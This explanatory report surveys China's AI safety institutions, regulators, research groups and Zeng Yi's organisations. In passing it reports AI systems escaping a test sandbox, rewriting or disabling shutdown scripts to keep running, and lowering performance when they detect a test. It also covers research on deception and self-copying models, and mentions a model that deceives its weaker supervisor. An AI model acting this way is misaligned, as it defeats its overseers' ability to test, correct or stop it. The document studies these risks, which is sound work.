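# China's AI safety community and its national AI safety networks

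## AI safety institutes and the Chinese institutions involved

China and the United States lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called it the world's largest open-source model, at 2.8 trillion parameters. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that in August K3 bypassed the controls of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for testing models. The sandbox belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body.

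China's official counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025 and is a network of existing universities and research bodies rather than a single government laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Four months later, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) still found no sign of these, nor of a website in Chinese. In mid-2026, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* still found it unclear whether the association had any power beyond that of its members. But it is hard to dismiss as a minor academic group, because the people behind it include China's only Turing Award winner and a former vice minister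 of foreign affairs.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests AI for risks. Britain's prime minister announced the first on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The British and American institutes, the first two, both launched around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (DigiChina, 2025, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*). Both have since dropped the term from their names, but it remains the general term for such bodies.

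*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the work of the British and American AI safety institutes into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what harmful things a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. For instance, testers may check whether a model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack, a question the British AI Safety Institute took up at its founding. In an early paper, the institute promised such tests both before and after a model's release. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its job in similar terms, saying that it tests leading systems before their public release, works with companies on their safeguards and informs ministers of the results.

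Research at these institutes includes work on "safety cases", which are a developer's structured arguments for why its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The institutes also contribute to standards by helping to write guidance that companies can follow voluntarily. They hold meetings, share methods and run joint testing exercises with their counterparts. This exchange matters a good deal for China, because a country without an institute has no obvious body to represent it.

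Britain and the United States renamed their institutes in 2025. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that "AI Security Institute" better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Announcing the change, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) told the centre to test commercial models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also told the centre to assess "adversary AI systems", which in practice include Chinese models.

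### The two meanings of *anquan*

Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security" would be hard to notice in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both. In *guojia anquan* (国家安全), "national security", the word means protection against hostile acts. When Chinese experts speak of an AI safety institute, it means keeping AI systems from doing harm. Even specialists disagree about which English word fits a given text. A national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China took effect in November 2025. Its drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), because they judged that it deals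 mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with sabotage.

That standard is also the best example of what Chinese regulators have mostly meant by AI *anquan*, which is content security. Content security means keeping a model's text and images from undermining the state's controls on public information. Severe risks are a separate category that covers large-scale harms such as AI-aided biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control (失控), where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

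The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are types of content that violate "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power. Others concern discrimination, commercial violations such as infringement of intellectual property, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An early draft of the technical document behind the standard mentioned AI deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, according to IAPS, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

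To test a model under the standard's reference method, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others, and updates it every month. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. A separate bank of at least 500 questions checks that the model refuses what it should. At least 500 more check that it answers ordinary questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

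The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined sample questions that one of the bodies central to the drafting had helped to write. In these questions, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity". When the group asked GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, about Taiwan's democratisation, the model replied that there was no such process. Zhipu was also the only Chinese company to sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. The term "AI safety" covers both political content control and commitments like those made in Seoul, and a company can take part in both without seeing a contradiction.

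TC260, which administers the content standard, has also written one of China's fullest official treatments of severe AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that lowered their performance once they detected a test. The committee also warns that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction beyond human control. The framework counts foreign export controls on chips and software among the *anquan* risks of AI as well. It is guidance, whereas the content standard supports a compulsory system in which a company must register its model with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public.

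Officials differ in which AI risks they put first. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that Chen began with political security, particularly hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Lee also complains more broadly that the word *anquan* blurs the boundary between frontier risk, public safety and the security of the regime. This seems fair, so a Chinese official's stated support for "AI safety" is weak evidence of concern about severe risks unless we know which harms the official meant.

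### The main Chinese bodies

No single Chinese body covers all the functions of an AI safety institute. Different bodies handle regulation, standards, testing and exchanges with other countries, and several of the bodies below do more than one of these jobs.

| Body | What it is and does |
|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The state's national research academy; its Institute of Automation employs Zeng Yi, a prominent researcher on AI ethics and safety |
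| Tsinghua University | Leading science and engineering university in Beijing; CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are there |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Government-backed institute that develops advanced AI and hosts an annual conference with a safety forum |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed institute that builds AI systems, safety benchmarks and a framework for managing frontier risks |
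| CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) | Think tank under the industry ministry; runs AI safety tests and leads an industry alliance |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity; writes AI safety standards and the governance framework |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Internet regulator; lead author and enforcer of the binding rules on AI, including registration and testing before release |
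| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) | Promotes industrial uses of AI, co-signs the regulator's rules and supplies technical support for them |
| Concordia AI | Beijing-based organisation outside the state's institutions; tracks, tests and convenes on AI safety |

### How universities and think tanks stand to the state

A Tsinghua professor or a Beijing institute is less independent of government than a Western academic or think tank usually is. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Sheehan adds that real political power lies with the party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside state organisations. Some of CnAISDA's members sit under ministries, and all are subject to state supervision.

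This closeness also gives academics a way to be heard. Chinese leaders rely on scholars for technical expertise and knowledge of foreign debates, so a professor can become what political scientists call a policy entrepreneur, an expert who works to place an idea on the government's agenda without holding the power to decide. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired a science ministry committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Through the committee, Xue could put a call to keep AI always under human control into a ministry document, though only as a principle without any means of enforcement.

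Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, all members of CnAISDA, also helped draft the content security standard, alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Chinese institutions therefore cannot be neatly sorted into those that care about severe risks and those that police political speech.

In this field, "independent" means only that a group, such as Concordia AI, is not part of a ministry or a state university. It does not imply freedom to campaign against party policy, though there is still room for disagreement that stops short of that. TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles, while a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the same risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, as Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in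 China reported.

Sheehan observes that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, and that those with power often lack the experience or the wish to engage. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping's chief of staff, but it has little practice discussing technical rules with foreign officials. CnAISDA, by contrast, exists to meet foreigners and is not formally part of the government, although Sheehan heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency.

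### What observers disagree about

Observers draw three conclusions from these facts. One is that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about severe risks and are changing Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues come close to this view. They call the association's emergence a significant victory for people who have long warned of catastrophe, and think those people may be influencing China's leaders. They also concede that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

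Sceptics argue from that concession that the association serves diplomacy, while "AI safety" within China remains largely a matter of state control. Much of their argument comes from Lee, who writes that the frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Their evidence on content comes from the China Media Project.

Others think CnAISDA's lack of staff and budget matters less, because a network can do the work of a single institute. Canada, France and India have also spread the work across existing organisations, and some CnAISDA members, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, already run evaluations.

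These three views partly overlap, but they lead to different expectations. If the network does an institute's work, its members should be testing Chinese models for help with weapons and loss of control, as well as for political content. If the experts shape policy, their warnings should be reflected in binding rules and company practice. If the association is chiefly a diplomatic instrument, it should have achieved more in meetings abroad than in testing models or influencing rules and companies, though its diplomacy could also fail if foreign institutes decline to work with it.

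## How a Chinese AI safety community formed

Some Chinese scientists worried about severe risks from AI well before any government had an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace this concern among technical experts to at least the late 2010s. At first it appeared mainly in statements of principle, such as the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. That year, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who is now close to CnAISDA, led work on another set of principles, which held that AI should be safe and controllable.

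Part of the worry came from Western books and papers. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, wrote with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any mental task. They drew on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than people, for possible countermeasures.

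In the same year, the science ministry committee that Xue Lan chaired, and on which Zeng Yi also sits, called for human control of AI in its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". Singer and colleagues treat this call as the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy.

China's binding rules in those years instead covered recommendation algorithms, in 2021, and deepfakes, in 2022. The 2022 rules required conspicuous labels on synthetic content. The call for human control may have gone no further partly because it had entered government through the science ministry, while the Cyberspace Administration, which was mainly concerned with content, took the lead on binding rules.

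The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies soon had chatbots of their own. According to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast about host Nathan Labenz's two-week visit, the government kept those companies from launching for roughly six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. The generative AI rules issued that July were milder than the draft and gave development and *anquan* equal weight. Singer and colleagues attribute the softening to the party's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

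Under these rules, regulators get access to a chatbot before the public does, and both the provincial and the national authorities must approve it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year. China required these pre-release checks some months before Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes, but the checks were mainly for content.

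### The turn in 2023

While officials were writing those rules, Chinese scientists were joining international discussions of AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, other leading Chinese academics and some business figures signed it, along with more than 100 prominent scientists and thinkers from around the world.

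The statement was easy to sign and proposed no rule or test, but it mattered in China because of who signed it. Singer and colleagues argue that senior Chinese figures, by signing such documents and attending the meetings that followed, made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though one that ranked below economic growth. In October Andrew Yao, China's Turing Award winner, helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in Oxfordshire. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) listed Yao, Zeng and the institute's dean, Zhang Ya-Qin, among those who signed the meeting's call for coordinated global action.

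The British government brought the Chinese state into the discussion by inviting it to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy. Britain made the major risks of frontier AI the summit's main subject. China had its own reasons to attend, as it had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier that set out how it wanted to take part in international rule-making.

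Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Wu stressed that AI must remain under human control and asked for stronger representation of developing countries. An expert committee of the same ministry had included the point about human control in its Ethical Norms two years earlier.

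China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also called for an inclusive global dialogue and continued research on frontier AI safety. The declaration did not oblige China to test any models, but Chinese scientists who raised catastrophic risk at home could now cite a text their government had signed.

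The summit also led to regular work between Chinese experts and foreign colleagues. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. Zeng joined its expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin became a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI joined the writing team. Some of these experts also wanted to copy the model of the new British and American institutes.

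Signs of change within China came quickly but unevenly. Concordia AI counted 10 forums on safety and governance out of 133 at the 2023 World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, and 15 out of 107 in 2024. The Zhongguancun Forum, a big science and technology conference in Beijing, had no AI forum on these topics in either year. In June 2024, the head of Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. Several influential industry associations had set up safety projects by then, but these dealt mostly with content and data security.

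Research on frontier safety also grew. Concordia found an average of about 6 papers a month from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. The Bletchley summit probably caused little of this increase, although the two coincided almost exactly. Many of the papers that came out that winter must have been under way before the summit, and ChatGPT had already given researchers everywhere a reason to study large models. The summit probably raised these researchers' standing more than it increased their number.

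### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's counts are the best record of the field's growth. The latest are in the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China*, which its newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) announced on 14 July. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported the report's main figures.

| Period | Frontier safety papers per month |
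|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | about 6 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 |
| 2024, whole year | 18 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The first three figures are averages and the last two are for single months, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but output clearly rose. At the start of 2025, Concordia thought interest might have levelled off because output had held steady through 2024, but the monthly figure doubled within half a year.

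To make the count, Concordia collects papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It keeps only those that study frontier systems, which it defines as large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research, and sorts them by subject. Alignment covers work on making a model's aims and actions beneficial to people. Robustness covers how a model holds up against manipulation, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round its safeguards. Monitoring covers safety evaluations and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Systemic safety covers wider risks, such as deepfakes and the misuse of AI in science. Concordia leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's files from theft.

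Counting only papers on frontier systems gives a clean set of papers but somewhat distorts the trend. In 2024 Concordia acknowledged that this rule excluded many safety papers on smaller models, and gave this as one reason its interpretability count was so low. If a laboratory moves the same research from a small model to a large one, its papers start to count even though its interest in safety hasn't grown. China's general boom in research on large models would also raise the count, even if safety's share of that research stayed the same.

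The label "Chinese" is also imprecise. One of the leading groups in the 2024 report belonged to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Concordia left it off a map of Chinese cities because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. Another was part of Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory.

More seriously, the count does not show what a paper is for. Alignment and robustness, the most popular subjects, are useful to anyone who wants a model to reliably refuse requests, whether for a nerve agent or for an account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES test, for example, checks for ordinary harmlessness and also for Chinese values such as harmony. The figures also do not measure money, full-time jobs or how companies use the findings. Concordia belongs to the community whose growth it reports, but it publishes its database and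 inclusion rules so others can check them.

For comparison, Labenz puts monthly output in the United States and other English-speaking countries at 50 to a few hundred papers. That range is too wide to tell whether China is behind in volume, or by how much. But dozens of research groups in China now publish on frontier safety, so it is no longer the interest of only a few eminent people.

### The main research groups

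Concordia calls a group "key" if at least one of its senior researchers has been among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. Authors in those positions usually guide the work. Concordia found 11 key groups in May 2024, 24 in December 2024 and 28 in July 2026. Of the latest 28, 20 are at universities. The other eight include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has co-authored roughly one paper in ten. In 2024 most of the key groups were in Beijing or Shanghai.

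The table lists some of the groups whose work *The State of AI Safety in China* described in 2024. "Unlearning" means removing something a model learned in training, and a watermark is a hidden signal that marks text as AI-generated.

| Group | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks; attacks that disguise a request as computer code |
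| Peking University, Yang Yaodong | Alignment as a social as well as a technical problem; weaker models that correct stronger ones |
| Peking University, Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab | Reading a model's "beliefs" from its internal activity |
| Tsinghua University, Statistical AI and Learning Group | Attacks on chatbots through images; jailbreaks of teams of AI agents |
| Fudan University, natural language processing group | Unlearning; watermarks; the safety of models that use tools |
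| Tianjin University, natural language processing laboratory | Tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness"; whether values carry over between languages |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI Security Lab | Risks of AI agents in scientific research |
| Microsoft Research Asia, Societal AI team | Written guidelines that steer a model; misuse of AI in chemistry |
| ByteDance, Responsible AI team | Unlearning; watermarks |

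Concordia judged the quality of this work by the records of the people who led it. In 8 of the 11 groups from 2024, at least one leader had been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference or ranked in the top 2 percent of their field by citations. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging. They show that established scientists had moved into safety, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the safety papers.

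Research topics have since moved closer to loss of control. Labenz lists Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that copy themselves, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and deception. Interpretability research, the weak spot in 2024, has grown. Labenz found that most of these papers have close Western counterparts. The Western influence is sometimes explicit. For example, a 2025 paper supervised by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a largely Western research agenda called Guaranteed Safe AI in its first paragraph.

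In a 2024 speech at WAIC, Zhou argued for a "45-degree line", on which a model's safety rises as fast as its capability. The phrase has become the field's best-known slogan. Labenz reports that Chinese researchers largely accept that their country's models are now below that line. The slogan suits a government that wants both growth and control, because developers can follow it by doing more safety work without slowing down.

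### Why the work sits in universities

In the United States, AI safety developed largely in small non-profit organisations. A few people with an unusual idea could persuade one wealthy donor to fund it, then pursue it for a decade. China has almost no non-profit sector of this kind, and Labenz found that universities do the equivalent work there.

Law and money help explain this. A 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, so a charity seems very unlikely to campaign against the government's AI plans. The Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign foundation to either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, and the money for such an activity must pass through that partner's bank account. A Western donor therefore cannot simply send a grant to three researchers in a Beijing flat, which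 is roughly how a Western group might start.

Chinese philanthropy doesn't easily fill the gap. Researchers at Tsinghua and the data firm Yishan Data estimated that Chinese charities received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Companies gave about 77 percent of it and individuals about 22 percent, so individual donors who might back an unpopular cause play a smaller part. Scientific research of all kinds received 14.6 billion yuan. There is no published figure for how much of that, if any, went to AI safety, and EconoTimes found none for the income of independent groups either. Nick Corvino, who wrote about these groups' prospects for the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, said they have "basically no money". That is one writer's judgement, but the available figures don't contradict it.

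Corvino adds that there are few established full-time jobs for independent safety researchers, and that firms selling safety services depend on paying customers. This favours problems companies already have, such as leaked data or a chatbot that says something illegal, over dangers that may be years away. Company funding for universities seems to favour the same kind of problem. On 18 November 2026 Alibaba and Huazhong University of Science and Technology agreed to set up a joint centre for "frontier security", according to TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*. Its first nine projects cover attacks on large models, the security of AI agents and devices, software security, and privacy.

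Basing AI safety research in universities has advantages. Labenz thinks AI safety entered academia faster in China than in America. A professor with a permanent post does not need to find a funder every year, and may have access to officials that a small non-profit would lack. But academic researchers have less freedom than a privately funded group to spend years on an idea their colleagues consider odd. Someone who wants to work on AI safety outside a university has few options, and the main one is Concordia AI.

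### The Tsinghua safety hub

A new centre at Tsinghua may ease that shortage. Tsinghua University (2026) listed the launch of the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) in its news for 21 July 2026, together with an international symposium on AI safety. The hub belongs to the university's College of AI, whose dean is Andrew Yao, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

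Labenz attended the launch, a couple of days before WAIC opened on 17 July, and the podcast has the only detailed account of it in English. The speakers repeatedly named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models, two centres where safety researchers from different organisations work side by side. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and hoped to join the leading ones. They planned to send Chinese students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing as residents. The founding board includes a European professor who is moving there.

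Residencies could give young researchers a way into the field other than a standard academic post, which is close to what Corvino finds missing. But the hub is part of a state university, so the residencies would widen the academic route without creating an independent one.

The launch slides listed several Western groups as prior work and inspiration, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Chinese researchers can easily follow such work. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that all four Western essays on advanced AI it examined appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China. One was *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous AI progress. The state media outlet The Paper covered it, and discussions of it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew nearly 200,000 views.

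Chinese researchers may follow the Western AI safety debate without taking part in all of it. Labenz asked one professor, who has published widely on AI safety, whether colleagues had read *AI 2027* or compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no to both, called the *AI 2027* scenario "too political", and asked whether Americans really had such lunch conversations.

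## The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zeng Yi's safety organisations

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, talks openly about AI and human extinction, including before the UN Security Council. He has founded or led at least eight centres, institutes and networks, several with confusingly similar names. Most of the Academy's visible work on AI safety has come through these bodies, though only some have money and staff, and others are little more than a name.

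### The Institute of Automation

The Academy was founded in 1949 and reports to the State Council. It advises the government on science and runs more than 100 research institutes and its own universities. Its Institute of Automation, in Beijing, works on control systems, pattern recognition and AI. The institute seems to have become a centre of AI ethics and safety largely because Zeng worked there.

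His own laboratory tries to build AI modelled on the brain. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, a page on the laboratory's site, also lists a post for him in the School of Humanities at the Academy's university in Beijing. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, an account of a lecture and interview at Peking University in November 2025, traces his interest in brain-like AI to the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, in which scientists try to build a machine with emotions. Zeng said a question about humanity's responsibilities towards AI had stayed with him since. His later safety work addresses both what people would owe such a machine and what it would owe them.

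The Academy's standing gave Zeng access to committees. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile by the British responsible AI research programme RAI UK, lists seats on the national AI governance committee and on the AI ethics sub-committee of China's science and technology ethics committee. It also lists expert groups at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

### From the Beijing AI Principles to a city institute

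The first result was the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of AI issued in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (including Zeng's) and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng headed the Beijing Academy's centre for AI ethics and safety at the time. Most of the 15 principles are general, such as that AI should do good and serve humanity. But one is to continue research into the risks of AGI and of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and another is to cooperate to avoid a malicious AI race. The principles were not binding, and the companies took on no duty to test or report anything. Still, they show that a state-backed group in Beijing could mention superintelligence in a public text two years before the science ministry's committee called for permanent human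 control.

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, is part of the Institute of Automation, so the Academy backs it. The centre has served mainly as a base for writing and for contacts abroad, particularly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches extreme risks at the University of Cambridge. By January 2023, the two were writing together about a series of workshops on AI ethics across cultures. Zeng's group also compiles the AGILE Index, which compares how countries govern AI.

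It is less clear who pays for the Center for Long-term AI. The Paris Peace Forum's page "Zeng Yi" and RAI UK both describe Zeng as its founding director, but neither names a government sponsor. The centre studies the distant future. "Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living Artificial Intelligence", by Zeng and two colleagues with ties to the centre, sets out rules for a society that people would share with AI systems at least as capable as themselves, and includes duties that people would have towards those systems.

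In June 2024 Zeng announced the Chinese AI Safety Network. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 IAPS survey by Elmgren and Guest, describes it as a network of organisations that Zeng appears to have set up, and counts it among several bodies that may have hoped to act as a national AI safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng (2024) argued in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* that China needed a network for cooperation on AI safety that would join government, industry and academia, along with laboratories and evaluation centres.

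There is little sign that the Chinese AI Safety Network did much. Elmgren and Guest saw limited activity from it and from similar bodies. Zeng's RAI UK profile, which is recent enough to include his newest laboratory, lists his network on AI and the UN's development goals but not this one. That is weak evidence, since biographies omit things for many reasons. But there is no good public evidence of who belongs to the network or that it still operates, so it seems safest to treat it as dormant.

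The June network is also easy to confuse with other initiatives. Singer and colleagues report that Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as China's rough equivalent of an AI safety institute. That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA took five months later. DigiChina found an anonymous website, online by that same September, that also used the Chinese name. It is unknown whether any of these grew out of the June network.

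The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is much more substantial. Several Beijing government bureaus set it up on 3 September 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Zeng became its head, and Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI institute, became his deputy. The city's economy and information technology bureau supervises it. Its core research teams come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and three universities, according to Liu Chao Lab, the website of a psychology group at Beijing Normal University that works with the institute. The institute's partners include RealAI, which sells AI security products, and Zhongke Wenge, a data analysis company.

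The English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, looks like a bid for status, and Elmgren and Guest read it that way. The Chinese name is more modest and includes the word "prospective", meaning forward-looking. At its founding the institute was reportedly working on a system for assessing AI ethics and safety and on a "Safe AI Foundation Model". It has since published its own tests, including ForesightSafety Bench. When CnAISDA, China's official counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, appeared in February 2025, its listed members included the Institute of Automation but not Beijing-AISI, although Zeng was one of the people behind the new association and Beijing-AISI has the name closest to "AI safety institute".

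The last of the domestic bodies is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Beijing unveiled it at the Zhongguancun Forum, and it existed by April 2025. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* says the Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's term for the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people aligned with human intentions. The laboratory has psychologists and brain scientists working on that problem, plans trials on frontier models and aims to produce a "Beijing Solution".

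Several of Zeng's organisations are to a large extent one research group with different sponsors, so counting them separately can overstate the number of Chinese safety organisations. On the group's main paper about superalignment, Zeng lists the key laboratory, Beijing-AISI, the brain-inspired AI laboratory and the Center for Long-term AI as affiliations, as do five of the other 15 authors. He also lists the Academy's university. A grant from a Beijing city science programme paid for the work.

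### Zeng's case for worrying, and for cooperating

Zeng was one of the experts who briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes the briefing as a sign that senior Chinese scientists take the danger from AI seriously. MIRI is among the most pessimistic groups in the field and has an interest in finding partners in China.

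Zeng told the council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. In the short term, he said, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and today's systems process information without understanding what life and death mean. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect human beings, and finding one could take decades.

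The long-term argument is the better of the two. It assumes only that a very capable machine is indifferent to people, not that it hates them. Zeng made the same point at Yenching Academy with ants. People are far stronger than ants and, when they think about ants at all, tend to ask what ants are good for. A superintelligence might look at people in the same way.

The short-term argument has a gap, because a system that manipulates people can do great harm without killing everyone. At Yenching, Zeng suggested that an AI model told to finish a huge calculation, whatever the consequences, might get rid of humans to take over all the computers. He added what he called a true military case, in which an AI system ordered to eliminate its targets by any means tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. This closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then withdrew,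 saying it was a thought experiment. Unless Zeng had another incident in mind, it shouldn't count as evidence. Tests of recent models, including some that rewrote a shutdown script, support the worry better.

His argument for cooperation starts from the same uncertainty. At a seminar in Beijing on 3 September 2024, the day the city founded his institute, Zeng said that AI safety work is not about countries competing for influence. Countries do it, China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports, because each faces risks that it cannot fully anticipate. His essay from the same seminar series fills in the steps:

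- No country has built an AI system whose safety it can guarantee.
- Countries that are ahead in AI meet its dangers first, and already record more incidents.
- AI runs on connected networks, so one country's failure can reach others.
- Each country therefore has its own reasons to want the others' safety work to succeed.

From this he concludes that countries should plan together for "potential catastrophic or existential risks", mainly through the United Nations. He also wants the field to move from reacting to known failures to studying how models work before they fail.

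This is a good argument for sharing safety research, but it doesn't rule out influence as a motive, because a country can want safer AI and also want to write the rules. The same essay criticises the "small yard and high fence", the American phrase for tight export controls on a few key technologies, and praises a UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China led. Beijing-AISI's description of its mission includes amplifying China's voice. A city-funded institute would probably find it hard to leave such a phrase out, so it shows what Zeng's sponsors expect for their money but little about what he personally wants.

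### Co-alignment

In April 2025, Zeng's group proposed a way to give a superintelligence a reason to protect people, which it might otherwise lack. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2025) argues that people and AI will have to shape their values together, because a superintelligence would not keep accepting values that people had imposed on it.

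Zeng and colleagues begin by criticising present methods. Developers now train models largely on human ratings of their answers, which stops working once people can no longer judge the answers. Proposed remedies include scalable oversight, where AI systems help people check other AI systems, and weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. When OpenAI researchers used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4, they recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a stronger model may learn to deceive its weaker supervisor without being caught, and that a real superintelligence might have no motive to keep learning from a weaker supervisor.

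Their alternative has two halves, which are supposed to work at the same time, and a final stage.

The first half is external oversight. Automated tools would search for differences between a model's values and human ones, explain their cause in terms people can follow, and correct them. Humans would still make the final decision and set red lines the system may not cross. The safeguards would have several levels and adapt as the AI grew more capable and human values changed.

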